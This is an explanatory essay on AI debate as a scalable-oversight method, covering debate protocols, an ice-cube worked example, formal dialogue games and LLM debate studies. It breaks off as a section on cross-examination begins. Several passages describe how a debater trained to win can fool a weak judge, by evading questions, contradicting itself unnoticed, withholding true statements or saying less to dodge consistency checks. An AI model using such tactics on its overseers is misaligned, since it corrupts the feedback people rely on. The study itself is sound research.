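# Can the Judge in an AI Debate Reward Coherent Argument over Persuasive but Incoherent Argument?

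## How AI debate works and what the judge is asked to reward

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a human or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which is then rewarded in training. Debate is one approach to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways that people with limited skill and time can give accurate feedback to systems that outperform them.

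Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started with tasks that a person can demonstrate and a model can learn by imitation. Other tasks are harder to demonstrate. A person cannot make a robot do a backflip by hand but can recognise a good one, so a model can learn it from human ratings. The hardest tasks are those where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. Another AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, and someone would then have to point that out. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two systems continue this exchange until a person has enough information to decide.

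### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

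Training uses self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go and chess programs. One network plays both sides and improves against itself, which also keeps the opponents evenly matched. The debate only produces the training signal, so the trained system can answer a question and stop at step 2. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

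Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. Two cooperating debaters could tell lies that are perfectly consistent with each other, and only an opponent with something to gain would have a reason to expose them.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, since an equally skilled opponent will expose anything else. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the idea with a picture that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle is centred on its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says the green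 is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass should also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's lies has to be consistent with everything around it, and eventually he can't find one that is.

Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one that could hold for some questions and judges but not others. They worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

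### A debate about an ice cube

For example, the judge might have to decide whether the water level in a glass of fresh water, filled to the brim, rises as an ice cube floating in it melts.

It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so a 30-gram cube pushes aside 30 grams, or 30 millilitres. After melting, the cube is 30 grams of water and needs the same 30 millilitres. In symbols, with ρ for density and V for volume:

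ρ(water) × V(displaced) = ρ(ice) × V(ice) = ρ(water) × V(melted)

so V(displaced) equals V(melted). The solid cube has a volume of about 33 millilitres, and the extra 3 stand above the surface. The physics page *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007), from the University of Illinois, adds a small correction: the melting ice cools the water, which shrinks a little, so the level drops very slightly.

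People often get this question wrong. When the University of Illinois' *Physics 101* gave students three possible answers, none drew more than 55% of the responses, so at least 45% were wrong.

Suppose that Alice and Bob are AI debaters, and that the judge remembers little physics.

1. Alice answers that the level stays the same, because the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into exactly that weight.
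2. Bob answers that the level rises. Part of the cube stands above the surface, where it takes up no room in the water. As the cube melts, that part runs down into a glass that is already full, and the water can only go over the rim.
3. Alice asks Bob how much water, by weight, the floating cube pushes aside.
4. Bob replies that anyone who follows the news knows what melting ice does to the level of the sea. Water expands when it freezes, Bob continues, which is why ice floats and why some of the cube is sitting up there waiting to come down.
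5. Alice objects that Bob has not answered, and that the ice now raising the seas comes mostly off the land, where it was not floating. The cube's meltwater exactly fills the space that the cube had taken up below the surface.
6. Bob closes by saying that a cube does not get any smaller by turning into water. Every bit of ice that stood above the rim must now find room below it, and there is none.

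Bob's argument is easy to follow and starts from something true, since part of the cube stands above the surface. But Bob never answers the question in move 3. Move 6 also contradicts move 4, because if water expands when it freezes, it shrinks again when it melts. Bob has the last word, so the judge has to notice the contradiction without anyone pointing it out.

### How a debate shrinks a large argument

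Alice's case can be drawn as a small tree, in which each claim rests on the claims beneath it:

- The level stays the same.
  - A. The floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water.
    - If the cube goes gently into a brimful glass, the water that spills weighs as much as the cube.
  - B. The cube weighs the same after it melts.
  - C. Equal weights of fresh water take up equal room.

To deny the top line, Bob must choose a branch under it to deny. If Bob denies A, the dispute comes down to the weight of some spilled water, which a judge can measure with a kitchen scale without knowing why things float. The debaters don't argue about the other branches, because both have accepted them. In the exchange above, Bob's closing move amounts to denying C, but Bob never says so.

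Debate saves little work on an argument this small. But in a tree ten levels deep with three supporting claims under every claim, the bottom level holds 59,049 claims, and a debate reaches only one of them. Irving and colleagues compared this to watching a game of Go. The right opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and an amateur can count the final score.

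For debate to work, the debaters have to stay on one line of argument. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If Alice had instead switched to Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. People are free to change their minds like this in conversation, but the rule assumes fully trained debaters who lead with their best argument. The debate ends when the losing side sees nothing further to say that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport.

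*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the method similarly, with the debaters zooming in on sub-problems along a single branch and the human ruling only on the last one. In the variant described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, however, the judge reads one continuous transcript and evaluates the entire argument, with no instruction to settle on a single crux. This makes the process less brittle and gives the judge far more text in which to spot a contradiction, but some questions become extremely laborious to resolve.

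### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a simple program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a powerful system gives H an answer with evidence, and H only has to check it, H can handle the class NP. A sudoku solution, for example, is easier to check than to find.

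With an opponent added, Alice offers x and Bob attacks it with y. Alice wins if some x survives every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and extends debate to harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

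Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100, a range far too large to search. She must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false as well, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred splits they are arguing about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. This is the only fact the judge has to check, because all the earlier checks were for consistency between Alice's counts.

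The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy for that reason. Later theorists have kept refining the rules, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol as constraining the debaters and specifying how the judge should evaluate them. "These do not add up" has an exact meaning for claims about primes, but there is no such test for Bob's remark about the sea.

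### Consultancy, hidden texts and critics

Researchers can test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and no opponent replies. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the consultant a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model can learn to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. In a consultancy about the ice cube, the judge might hear only Bob. The judge could still ask him questions, but no opponent would point out that he had dodged one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also included direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help.

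Many experiments rely on *information asymmetry*, where the debaters can see a source text that the judge cannot. This substitutes for a gap in ability, which is hard to arrange while people still know more than the models on many subjects. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The judge saw the arguments plus short certified quotations, which could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story per round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, likewise gave the debaters a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the text. A debater in this set-up can win by finding the decisive sentence, whereas the ice-cube judge can already see all the information and must reason about it.

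Debates also differ in how debaters get their sides. In the 2018 game nobody has to lie, because each debater chooses its answer. Khan and colleagues instead assigned each debater an answer, one of which was wrong. Other researchers use a *proposer*, which offers an answer, and a *critic*, which attacks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, so both could win or both could lose. They also let the consultant in their comparison defend its own answer, because forcing a consultant to argue for something false makes debate look better than it is.

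### Four properties that come apart

A judge who does not know whether the level rises has to rely on other signs. Four properties matter, and everyday praise such as "a good argument" does not distinguish between them.

*Coherence* means that a debater's statements are consistent with one another and that its reasons are relevant to its claim. *Responsiveness* means that a move answers the question or objection it is meant to address. *Persuasiveness* is how likely an argument is to win the judge's verdict, whether or not it is sound. *Truth* here is a property of the answer under debate, and it does not depend on what anyone says about that answer.

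Researchers who study argument quality make similar distinctions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects definitions of qualities including relevance (whether a premise contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion), sufficiency (whether an argument rebuts foreseeable counterarguments), and effectiveness (whether it persuades its audience). Cogency, in the same taxonomy, requires more than coherence because the premises must also be worth believing.

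Persuasiveness is the easiest of the four to measure. Khan and colleagues counted how often a judge picked each debater's answer, and had the debaters swap sides because some answers are easier to defend. They called a debater more persuasive than its opponent if it won more than half the time on average. This measure can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

The table gives four statements about the ice cube, each with only one of the properties. All four follow Alice's question about how much water the cube pushes aside.

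| Statement | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Water takes up more room than the same weight of ice, so the melted cube needs more space and the level rises. | Coherence: the conclusion follows from the premise. | The premise and the answer are false, Alice's question goes unanswered, and a judge who has seen a bottle burst in a freezer will not believe it. |
| It pushes aside half its weight, says a debater who has just said that it pushes aside all of it, and the level rises. | Responsiveness: it answers exactly what Alice asked. | It contradicts the speaker's earlier statement, supports a false answer and loses the judge. |
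| Everyone knows what melting ice does to the seas, says Bob, who goes on to contradict himself. | Persuasiveness, if the judge votes for Bob. | The question goes unanswered, the story is inconsistent and the answer is false. |
| The level stays the same because ice is transparent. | Truth: the answer is right. | The reason has no bearing on the claim, the question goes unanswered and no judge would be convinced. |

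Debate is useful to the extent that scrutiny from an opponent makes true arguments more persuasive than false ones. Rewarding coherence and responsiveness could help, because a judge can check both from the transcript without knowing the subject. But a judge who rewards them can still favor the wrong side, since an honest debater can misspeak and a careful liar can stay consistent.

### From verdict to reward

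The usual set-up has no separate score for coherence. The judge's verdict on the debate sets the reward. If Bob wins, training reinforces everything Bob said, including the evasion in move 4 and the contradiction in move 6.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how debate works with current models. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges. The researchers sample the judge eight times and average the votes. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. In the version where Alice also writes a rebuttal, the rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution. The researchers penalise overlong critiques and rebuttals and bad formatting, but not self-contradiction.

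The judge's instructions say to decide solely on whether Alice's original final answer is correct, and to ignore persuasive language. A correct answer should therefore win even if the reasoning behind it is broken. Nothing enforces the instruction to ignore persuasive language, so a debater who sways the judge with it still earns the reward.

Other scoring rules change how much a debater gains but not what the judge evaluates. Michael and colleagues had the judge state a probability for each answer, and scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to its side. A debater scores −1 if the judge's final probability for its side is 50%, and −2 if it is 25%. Irving and colleagues saw a reason to prefer graded scores, which is that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind has an incentive to gamble, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight. A misleading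 argument may be the gamble that succeeds.

The 2018 paper comes close to rewarding good conduct. Irving and colleagues treated one exposed flaw as enough to defeat an argument, and they also suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, even if this leaves the original question unsettled. That suggestion can conflict with an instruction to judge only the answer. Suppose the ice-cube debate runs one move longer, and Alice uses it to show that Bob's account of freezing and melting was misleading. A judge who accepts this but still suspects that the glass will overflow would vote for Alice under the 2018 suggestion, but for Bob if told to consider only which answer is correct.

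## Formal rules for coherent and responsive argument, and their limits

The judge in the ice-cube debate has to notice without help that Bob contradicts himself and never answers Alice's question. Philosophers and computer scientists have written rules that define both faults exactly, so that someone can check for them without knowing physics. They treat an argument as a game whose rules fix which moves a speaker may make at each point, what each move commits the speaker to, and who is ahead. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main systems and adopts Carlson's (1983) distinction between logic, which defines when a proposition is true, and a dialogue system, which defines when an utterance is appropriate, meaning that it furthers the purpose of the conversation.

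### Keeping a public record

The modern work starts with the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) gave each speaker a *commitment store*, a public record of what the speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Most later systems update the store in the same way. Claiming something, conceding it, or using it as a premise adds it to the speaker's store. Retracting it removes it, and asking "why?" leaves the store unchanged.

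The store records a speaker's commitments, which can differ from the speaker's beliefs. A guilty suspect who pleads innocent is committed to the claim that he is innocent but believes he is guilty. This suits a debate judge, who can read what a debater said but not what it thinks. The judge can then check a debater's coherence by looking for a contradiction in its store.

A consistency check does not make speakers respond to each other. Mackenzie's 1979 system lets a speaker demand that an opponent with two conflicting commitments give one of them up. But as Prakken points out, it permits a conversation in which one person claims p, the other claims q, the first asks about r, the other denies r, and the first withdraws s, which nobody had mentioned.

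In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe added stricter rules about replying. They split each speaker's commitment store into assertions, which the speaker must defend if challenged, and concessions, which need no defense. In their "permissive persuasion dialogue", each turn must answer everything in the opponent's last turn. The speaker must concede or challenge every premise, including the unstated one that links the premises to the conclusion. If a speaker's commitments come to imply something the opponent has asserted, the speaker must either concede it or take back one of those commitments.

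Under these rules Bob would have to say whether he accepts each of Alice's claims, instead of replying with a different story: that the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, that it melts into exactly that weight, and that the level must then stay the same. If he accepts all three, he has conceded the debate. If he challenges one, the dispute narrows to a single branch of Alice's tree, as Irving and colleagues intended.

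Walton and Krabbe's rules are too rigid for most real arguments, however, because speakers cannot postpone a reply or make counterarguments. Prakken applied the rules to a short conversation in which Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one, but says newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. The rules require her to concede or challenge Paul's unstated premise that a car with an airbag is safe. If she concedes it, she loses the argument, and if she challenges it, Paul has to defend it, which he never does in the original conversation.

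### Attack, surrender and the current winner

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents a looser system. Every move after the first either attacks or surrenders to one earlier move by the other side, though not necessarily the latest one.

| Move | How to attack it | How to surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a claim | Ask why | Concede the claim |
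| Ask why | Give an argument for the claim | Retract the claim |
| Give an argument | Ask why about a premise, or give an argument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |

A debater can defeat an argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion, by denying a premise, or by accepting the premises but denying that they support the conclusion. Paul does the last of these when he agrees that the newspapers reported faulty airbags but says newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Nobody can attack a concession or a retraction, so either one ends that line of dispute.

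Each attacking move has a status:

- A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is out.
- Otherwise it is *out*.

A move that nobody has answered is therefore in. To find the status of the opening move, one starts with the latest replies and works back. The side that opened is winning if its opening move is in, and the other side is winning if it is out. (Prakken adds a refinement for arguments in which a speaker concedes one premise and challenges another.)

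This determines a winner at every point in the debate, even if no one concedes. Earlier philosophical systems usually had no winner until one side conceded or withdrew the main claim, so a speaker could avoid losing by talking until the other side got tired.

An attacking move is *relevant* if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same target would have been relevant. Under the strict version of the rules, every reply must be relevant, and the side that is behind keeps the turn until it gets ahead. A weaker version also lets a speaker who is already ahead add attacks, if each one gives the speaker another way of winning or takes one away from the opponent.

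Prakken treats consistency as a separate, optional rule: no move may make the speaker's own commitment store inconsistent.

A theorem connects this game to logic. It assumes that nobody surrenders and that both sides make every argument that can be built from the statements made in the dialogue. The side that opened is then winning exactly when those statements support its claim, leaving out arguments whose premises a speaker has failed to defend. Fan and Toni, in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, prove a similar connection for a different family of dialogues. The assumption that both sides make every available argument is strong. A debater who overlooks a good reply can lose a case that the statements support.

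### The ice-cube debate as a formal game

Here is the ice-cube debate translated into Prakken's moves. Alice defends the claim that the level stays the same. Neither side's arguments outrank the other's, so an argument for the opposite conclusion counts as defeating the argument it attacks.

| Move | Formal version | Target | Move 1 is now | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice | The level stays the same, since the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into exactly that weight. | None | In | Alice |
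| 2. Bob | The level rises, since part of the cube stands above the surface, and that part will need room that the full glass lacks. | Move 1 | Out | Bob |
| 3. Alice | Why will that part need extra room? | Move 2 | In | Alice |
| 4. Bob | It will, since melting ice raises the seas, and water expands when it freezes. | Move 3 | Out | Bob |
| 5. Alice | The seas are no guide to the glass, since the ice now raising them comes mostly off the land. | Move 4 | In | Alice |
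| 6. Bob | The part above the surface will need extra room, since a cube does not get smaller when it melts. | Move 3 | Out | Bob |

We compute the winner by working backward from the last moves. Nobody has answered moves 5 and 6, so both are in. Move 5 puts move 4 out. Bob has answered move 3 twice, with moves 4 and 6. Move 4 is out, but move 6 is in, and one successful answer is enough to put move 3 out. Nothing else attacks move 2, so move 2 is in, move 1 is out, and Bob wins.

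Every move in the table changed the status of move 1, so every move is relevant, even the remark about the seas. The table leaves out two things Alice said in move 5. One is her complaint that Bob had not answered, which has no equivalent among the formal moves. The other is her point that the meltwater fills the space the cube had taken up. This would be a second attack on move 2, but the strict rules end her turn as soon as she is ahead. The weaker rules would allow it, and Bob would have to answer it too.

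At the end of the debate the commitment stores look like this:

- **Alice:** the level stays the same; the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water; it melts into exactly that weight; the ice now raising the seas comes mostly off the land; the seas are no guide to the glass.
- **Bob:** the level rises; part of the cube stands above the surface; that part will need room that the full glass lacks; melting ice raises the seas; water expands when it freezes; a cube does not get smaller when it melts.

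Alice's store is consistent, but the last two entries in Bob's conflict. With the consistency rule in force, Bob cannot make move 6. His only answer to move 3 is then move 4, which is out. So move 3 is in, move 2 is out, move 1 is in, and Alice wins.

Under these rules, Bob could not take back what he said about freezing and then make move 6. A speaker may retract a premise only in reply to a challenge, and Alice never challenged that one. In Mackenzie's gentler remedy, the opponent demands that the speaker give up one of the conflicting statements. This would not have helped Alice, because Bob made the last move. Someone other than the opponent has to apply the consistency rule to the final move.

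### A consistent story can still be false

Suppose Bob leaves out the sentence about freezing and mentions only the seas in move 4. Move 6 then conflicts with nothing in his store. He wins under every rule above even though his answer is still wrong.

The consistency rule exposed Bob's inconsistency because he had volunteered a true statement that he did not need. Debaters trained under this rule could learn to say less. With another turn, Alice could point out that ice shrinks as it melts, but Bob could then reply. The last speaker keeps some advantage in any debate of fixed length.

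Without a limit on length, a speaker can keep asking for reasons forever, first asking why p, then hearing that p follows from q and asking why q, and so on. Prakken mentions two remedies. Both sides can agree at the start on a body of facts that nobody may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the claim it keeps questioning. Human speakers are often cooperative enough not to need these measures. Prakken expected more trouble from self-interested software, which "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing", and a model trained to win debates is software of this kind.

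### Someone has to translate

Alice actually asked how much water the cube pushes aside. The 2005 system has no move for questions like that, so the table replaces hers with a challenge to Bob's premise that the top of the cube would need extra room. Any argument for that premise then counts as a reply.

Bob's evasion breaks the rules if Alice's question is translated as a different move. The 2006 review lists a move for asking whether the other speaker thinks something is the case. If Alice uses it to ask whether the cube pushes aside its own weight of water, Bob can say that it does, say that it does not, or decline to commit himself. His remark about the seas does none of these, so it is not a legal reply under this translation, even though his behaviour is the same.

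Prakken acknowledges that this notion of relevance covers only the structure of a dialogue. "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could be a relevant move under the definition, although no court would accept it. The reply structure guarantees that a move is addressed to an objection, but whether the move answers the objection depends on which inferences the underlying logic allows, and someone has to choose those as well.

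The contradiction in Bob's store also depends on the translation. If the translator writes "water expands when it freezes" as x and "a cube does not get smaller when it melts" as k, the two symbols are compatible. A checker finds the conflict only if the translator writes both sentences as statements about the volume of the same weight of ice and water, or adds a rule that melting undoes freezing.

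Much of an ordinary argument goes unsaid. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil gives the example of Paul, who argues that a newspaper should not publish information about an affair of Tony Blair's, because Blair is no longer a public figure and the information is not in the public interest. Trevor replies, "but Blair is UN envoy for the Middle East". The word "but" signals an attack. Trevor might mean that Blair is still a public figure, that the affair is a matter of public interest, or that the newspaper should publish anyway. Each reading attacks a different part of Paul's argument and adds something different to Trevor's store.

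Modgil suggests that software could notice the gap and prompt Paul to ask what Trevor meant. Asking is better than guessing, but it takes up turns, and a debater who benefits from the ambiguity has no reason to answer clearly.

### Corrections and retreats

An honest debater should withdraw a mistaken claim, but a dishonest one may withdraw a claim simply because the opponent has found its weak point, and then try something else. Both withdrawals look the same in the commitment store, because each just removes the claim. Prakken notes, following Walton and Krabbe, that the more freely a system allows retraction, the less coherent its dialogues can become.

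Prakken's own rules make commitments hard to withdraw, and this can hurt the honest side. Suppose Alice, defending the claim that the cube weighs the same after melting, carelessly says that ice and water are equally dense. Bob asks why. Alice sees the mistake and gives the better reason that nothing has left the glass. Bob now argues that ice is less dense than water, so the cube must shrink and the level must fall. The right answer is that ice is indeed less dense, but the extra volume was above the surface.

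Alice can't say this, because her careless statement is still in her store and agreeing that ice is less dense would contradict it. She can't withdraw the statement either. She has already replaced it with a better reason, so withdrawing it would not affect who is ahead and would count as irrelevant. Prakken uses an abstract dialogue with the same structure to show that some of the fairness results fail once the consistency rule is added, so a debater with a sound case may have no legal way to make it.

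Looser rules let a speaker abuse retraction by using the same statement in two branches of an argument, retracting it in one and still relying on it in the other. Each reply belongs to one place in the tree, while the commitment store covers the whole debate, and Prakken's systems do not fully reconcile the two. Barring speakers from ever recommitting to a proposition they have retracted would stop the abuse, but it would also punish anyone who retracts a true statement by mistake. Walton and Krabbe's useful partial remedy is to allow a retraction only if the speaker's remaining commitments no longer imply the retracted statement, so Bob could not disown a conclusion while keeping all the premises that lead to it.

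A judge can at least check whether a debater who withdraws a claim also gives up the arguments that depended on it, as someone correcting a mistake should be willing to do.

### How hard the checking is

Checking two statements for a contradiction is easy, but a set of statements can be inconsistent even when every pair is compatible. For example, someone could say that a floating ice cube displaces its own weight of water, that it melts into that same weight of water, that equal weights of water take up equal space, and that the water level rises as the cube melts. Any three of these statements can be true together, but not all four.

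In propositional logic, where each basic statement is either true or false, a general check must determine whether some assignment of truth values makes every statement in the store true. With 20 basic statements, there are 1,048,576 assignments. There are shortcuts, but the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. No known method is guaranteed to solve these problems in polynomial time.

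Modgil observes that much of the theory assumes speakers with unlimited resources who have already checked their premises for consistency. Mackenzie avoided this difficulty by committing speakers only to the "immediate" consequences of what they accept. A speaker who accepts p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" is committed to q but not to r. This standard is realistic for people, but it allows any contradiction that takes more than a step or two to reach.

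An opponent leaves the judge with much less work. Alice can look for the four statements that clash, and the judge then has to examine only those four. But Alice has to find them, and she needs a turn to point them out.

Choosing what to say is also hard. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which each player knows some rules that the other does not. Once one player uses a rule, both may use it. In one example, both players accept the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b.

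- The proponent privately knows that a leads to b, that d leads to c, and that c leads to b.
- The opponent privately knows that c leads to e, and that e and f together lead to not-b.

The proponent wins by saying only that a leads to b. If she also gives the argument through c, the opponent uses c to argue for e, and then e to argue for not-b.

In a companion example, the proponent knows that a leads to b and that d leads to not-c. The opponent knows that f leads to c, and that c and d together lead to not-b. If the proponent plays only its first rule, it loses, because the opponent can establish c and then not-b. To block this attack, the proponent has to add that d leads to not-c, which puts c in doubt. So neither saying as little as possible nor saying everything is a safe policy. With 30 private rules there are more than a billion combinations to consider, and Governatori and colleagues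 proved that deciding which to play is NP-complete, even though working out what a given set of rules establishes is easy.

The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs exponential time. Governatori and colleagues' result still stands. An algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still be much slower than polynomial time, and whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time remains an open question.

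NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a six-move debate about an ice cube is far from that case. The result matters more for the theory of AI debate, which assumes that both debaters find the best move. If one of them misses it, the formal winner may be the side that searched better. The first example also raises a concern about a method meant to inform a judge, because the proponent wins by withholding something she knows to be true.

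### Language models under formal rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform called PERSUASIO on Prakken's 2006 framework. A language model translates the debate into the framework's terms by labelling each sentence as a claim, a challenge, a concession and so on, and updating the speaker's commitment store. The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI systems. The systems used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each on its own, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

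The study included 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare: 144 between models, 36 between a human and a model, and 12 between humans. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own. A debate with no result after 40 turns counted as a draw, as did any debate with a human debater that ran past 30 minutes. Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, giving 9,702 judgements.

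The crowd ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 humans. In the ranking by debate results, a human came first and humans took five of the top ten places. The two systems the crowd liked best, the GPT-4o and Grok 3 teams with the database, came 13th and 14th in the debates. One student finished last with the crowd but tenth in the debates. The two rankings put about 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters in opposite orders.

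Robinson and colleagues call the debate results a measure of "logical persuasiveness" and conclude that fluent models argue less rigorously than they appear to. The results support that conclusion only weakly. PERSUASIO did not compute which moves were in or out. Each model decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, so a debater with a bad case could avoid losing by refusing to concede, while one that admitted a good point could lose for doing so. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that models may differ in how willing they are to concede. They also ran no significance tests, and with 192 debates among 22 debaters, each averaged only about 17. Mistral Medium on its own, which came second in the debate ranking, never faced a human.

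The study does show that the speakers a crowd finds persuasive are often not the ones who get their opponents to give in. Individual crowdworkers agreed with one another only weakly, but people on the left and right, as groups, ranked the speakers in nearly the same order, as did men and women. Averaging over many judges might therefore not remove a judge's taste for a certain style.

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues did not use formal moves. Their algorithm, ArgRank, scores each debater in three steps.

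1. A language model compares every ordered pair of statements in the debate and estimates how far the first supports the second. The result is a number from 0 for a full attack to 1 for full support, with about 0.5 for statements that have little to do with each other.
2. PageRank, the algorithm that Google Search first used to rank web pages, turns these numbers into a rating for each statement. A statement rates highly if other highly rated statements support it.
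3. Each debater's score is the average rating of its statements.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob make two statements each, and each statement attacks both of the opponent's statements with a weight of 0.1. Alice's statements support each other with a weight of 0.6, and Bob's with a weight of 0.9. With PageRank's usual settings, Bob gets 56% of the total score and Alice gets 44%. If Bob's statements instead contradict each other, with a weight of 0.1, his share drops to 31%. So ArgRank penalises contradiction heavily, but it can also score false statements above true ones when the false ones support each other more strongly.

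Bricman and colleagues chose this design because an opponent could otherwise win by flatly denying whatever the proponent said. Under ArgRank, the denials must also be coherent. The graded scores also suit training better than a plain win or loss, and the team used them as the reward for DebateGPT, a debating model that improved by arguing against itself.

The scores can be no better than the comparisons in the first step. Bricman and colleagues report that the best models in mid-2021 labelled 93% of pairs correctly on a standard test of whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. A debate of a dozen statements has 132 ordered pairs, so even at that accuracy about nine would be wrong. The models learned from human labels and reproduce the labellers' systematic errors. ArgRank also cannot directly detect the four-way contradiction about the ice cube, because it compares statements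 two at a time. When Bricman and colleagues benchmarked ArgRank and DebateGPT to see whether their planned applications were feasible, they reported "fundamental issues" as well as opportunities for improvement.

### Formal models as an aid to reasoning

Formal dialogue models may be more useful for helping people reason than for replacing their verdicts. Researchers have already used them in tutoring software and in tools for group argument. Modgil argues for this use in general, drawing on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that reasoning evolved for producing and evaluating arguments in conversation. On their account, people thinking alone look for reasons to believe what they already believe, and in discussion others raise the objections they would have missed.

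Modgil proposes software that would tell students who is currently winning an argument, which moves they need to answer to change that, and what arguments they could make from the statements already in the commitment stores. The same models could structure discussions between people and AI systems about ethical questions, with the AI contributing information and the people contributing their values.

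A working example is a system that uses templates to help clinicians argue about whether a particular organ is suitable for a particular patient. A clinician can use one template to argue that, in certain circumstances, an action will have an effect that achieves a goal and promotes a value. Each part of the template comes with questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action has undesirable side effects. The developers found that general-purpose templates gave clinicians too little practical guidance, so they had to write versions specific to medicine. A judge overseeing debates on many subjects would probably face the same problem.

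In AI debate, such a tool could show the judge that move 3 has no proper answer, or set Bob's two statements about freezing and melting side by side, leaving the judge to decide whether they conflict. But Modgil notes that the evidence that people reason better together assumes they share an interest in finding the truth. In this debate only the judge has that interest, because Alice and Bob are rewarded for winning.

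## Catching a debater who contradicts itself or shifts its meaning

Formal rules can expose a contradiction once someone has settled what each statement means, but a debater rewarded for winning may prefer to leave its meaning unclear. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when it had people argue about physics before judges who did not know the answers. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes these debates and the team's remedy, *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent.

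### Experts arguing in front of laypeople

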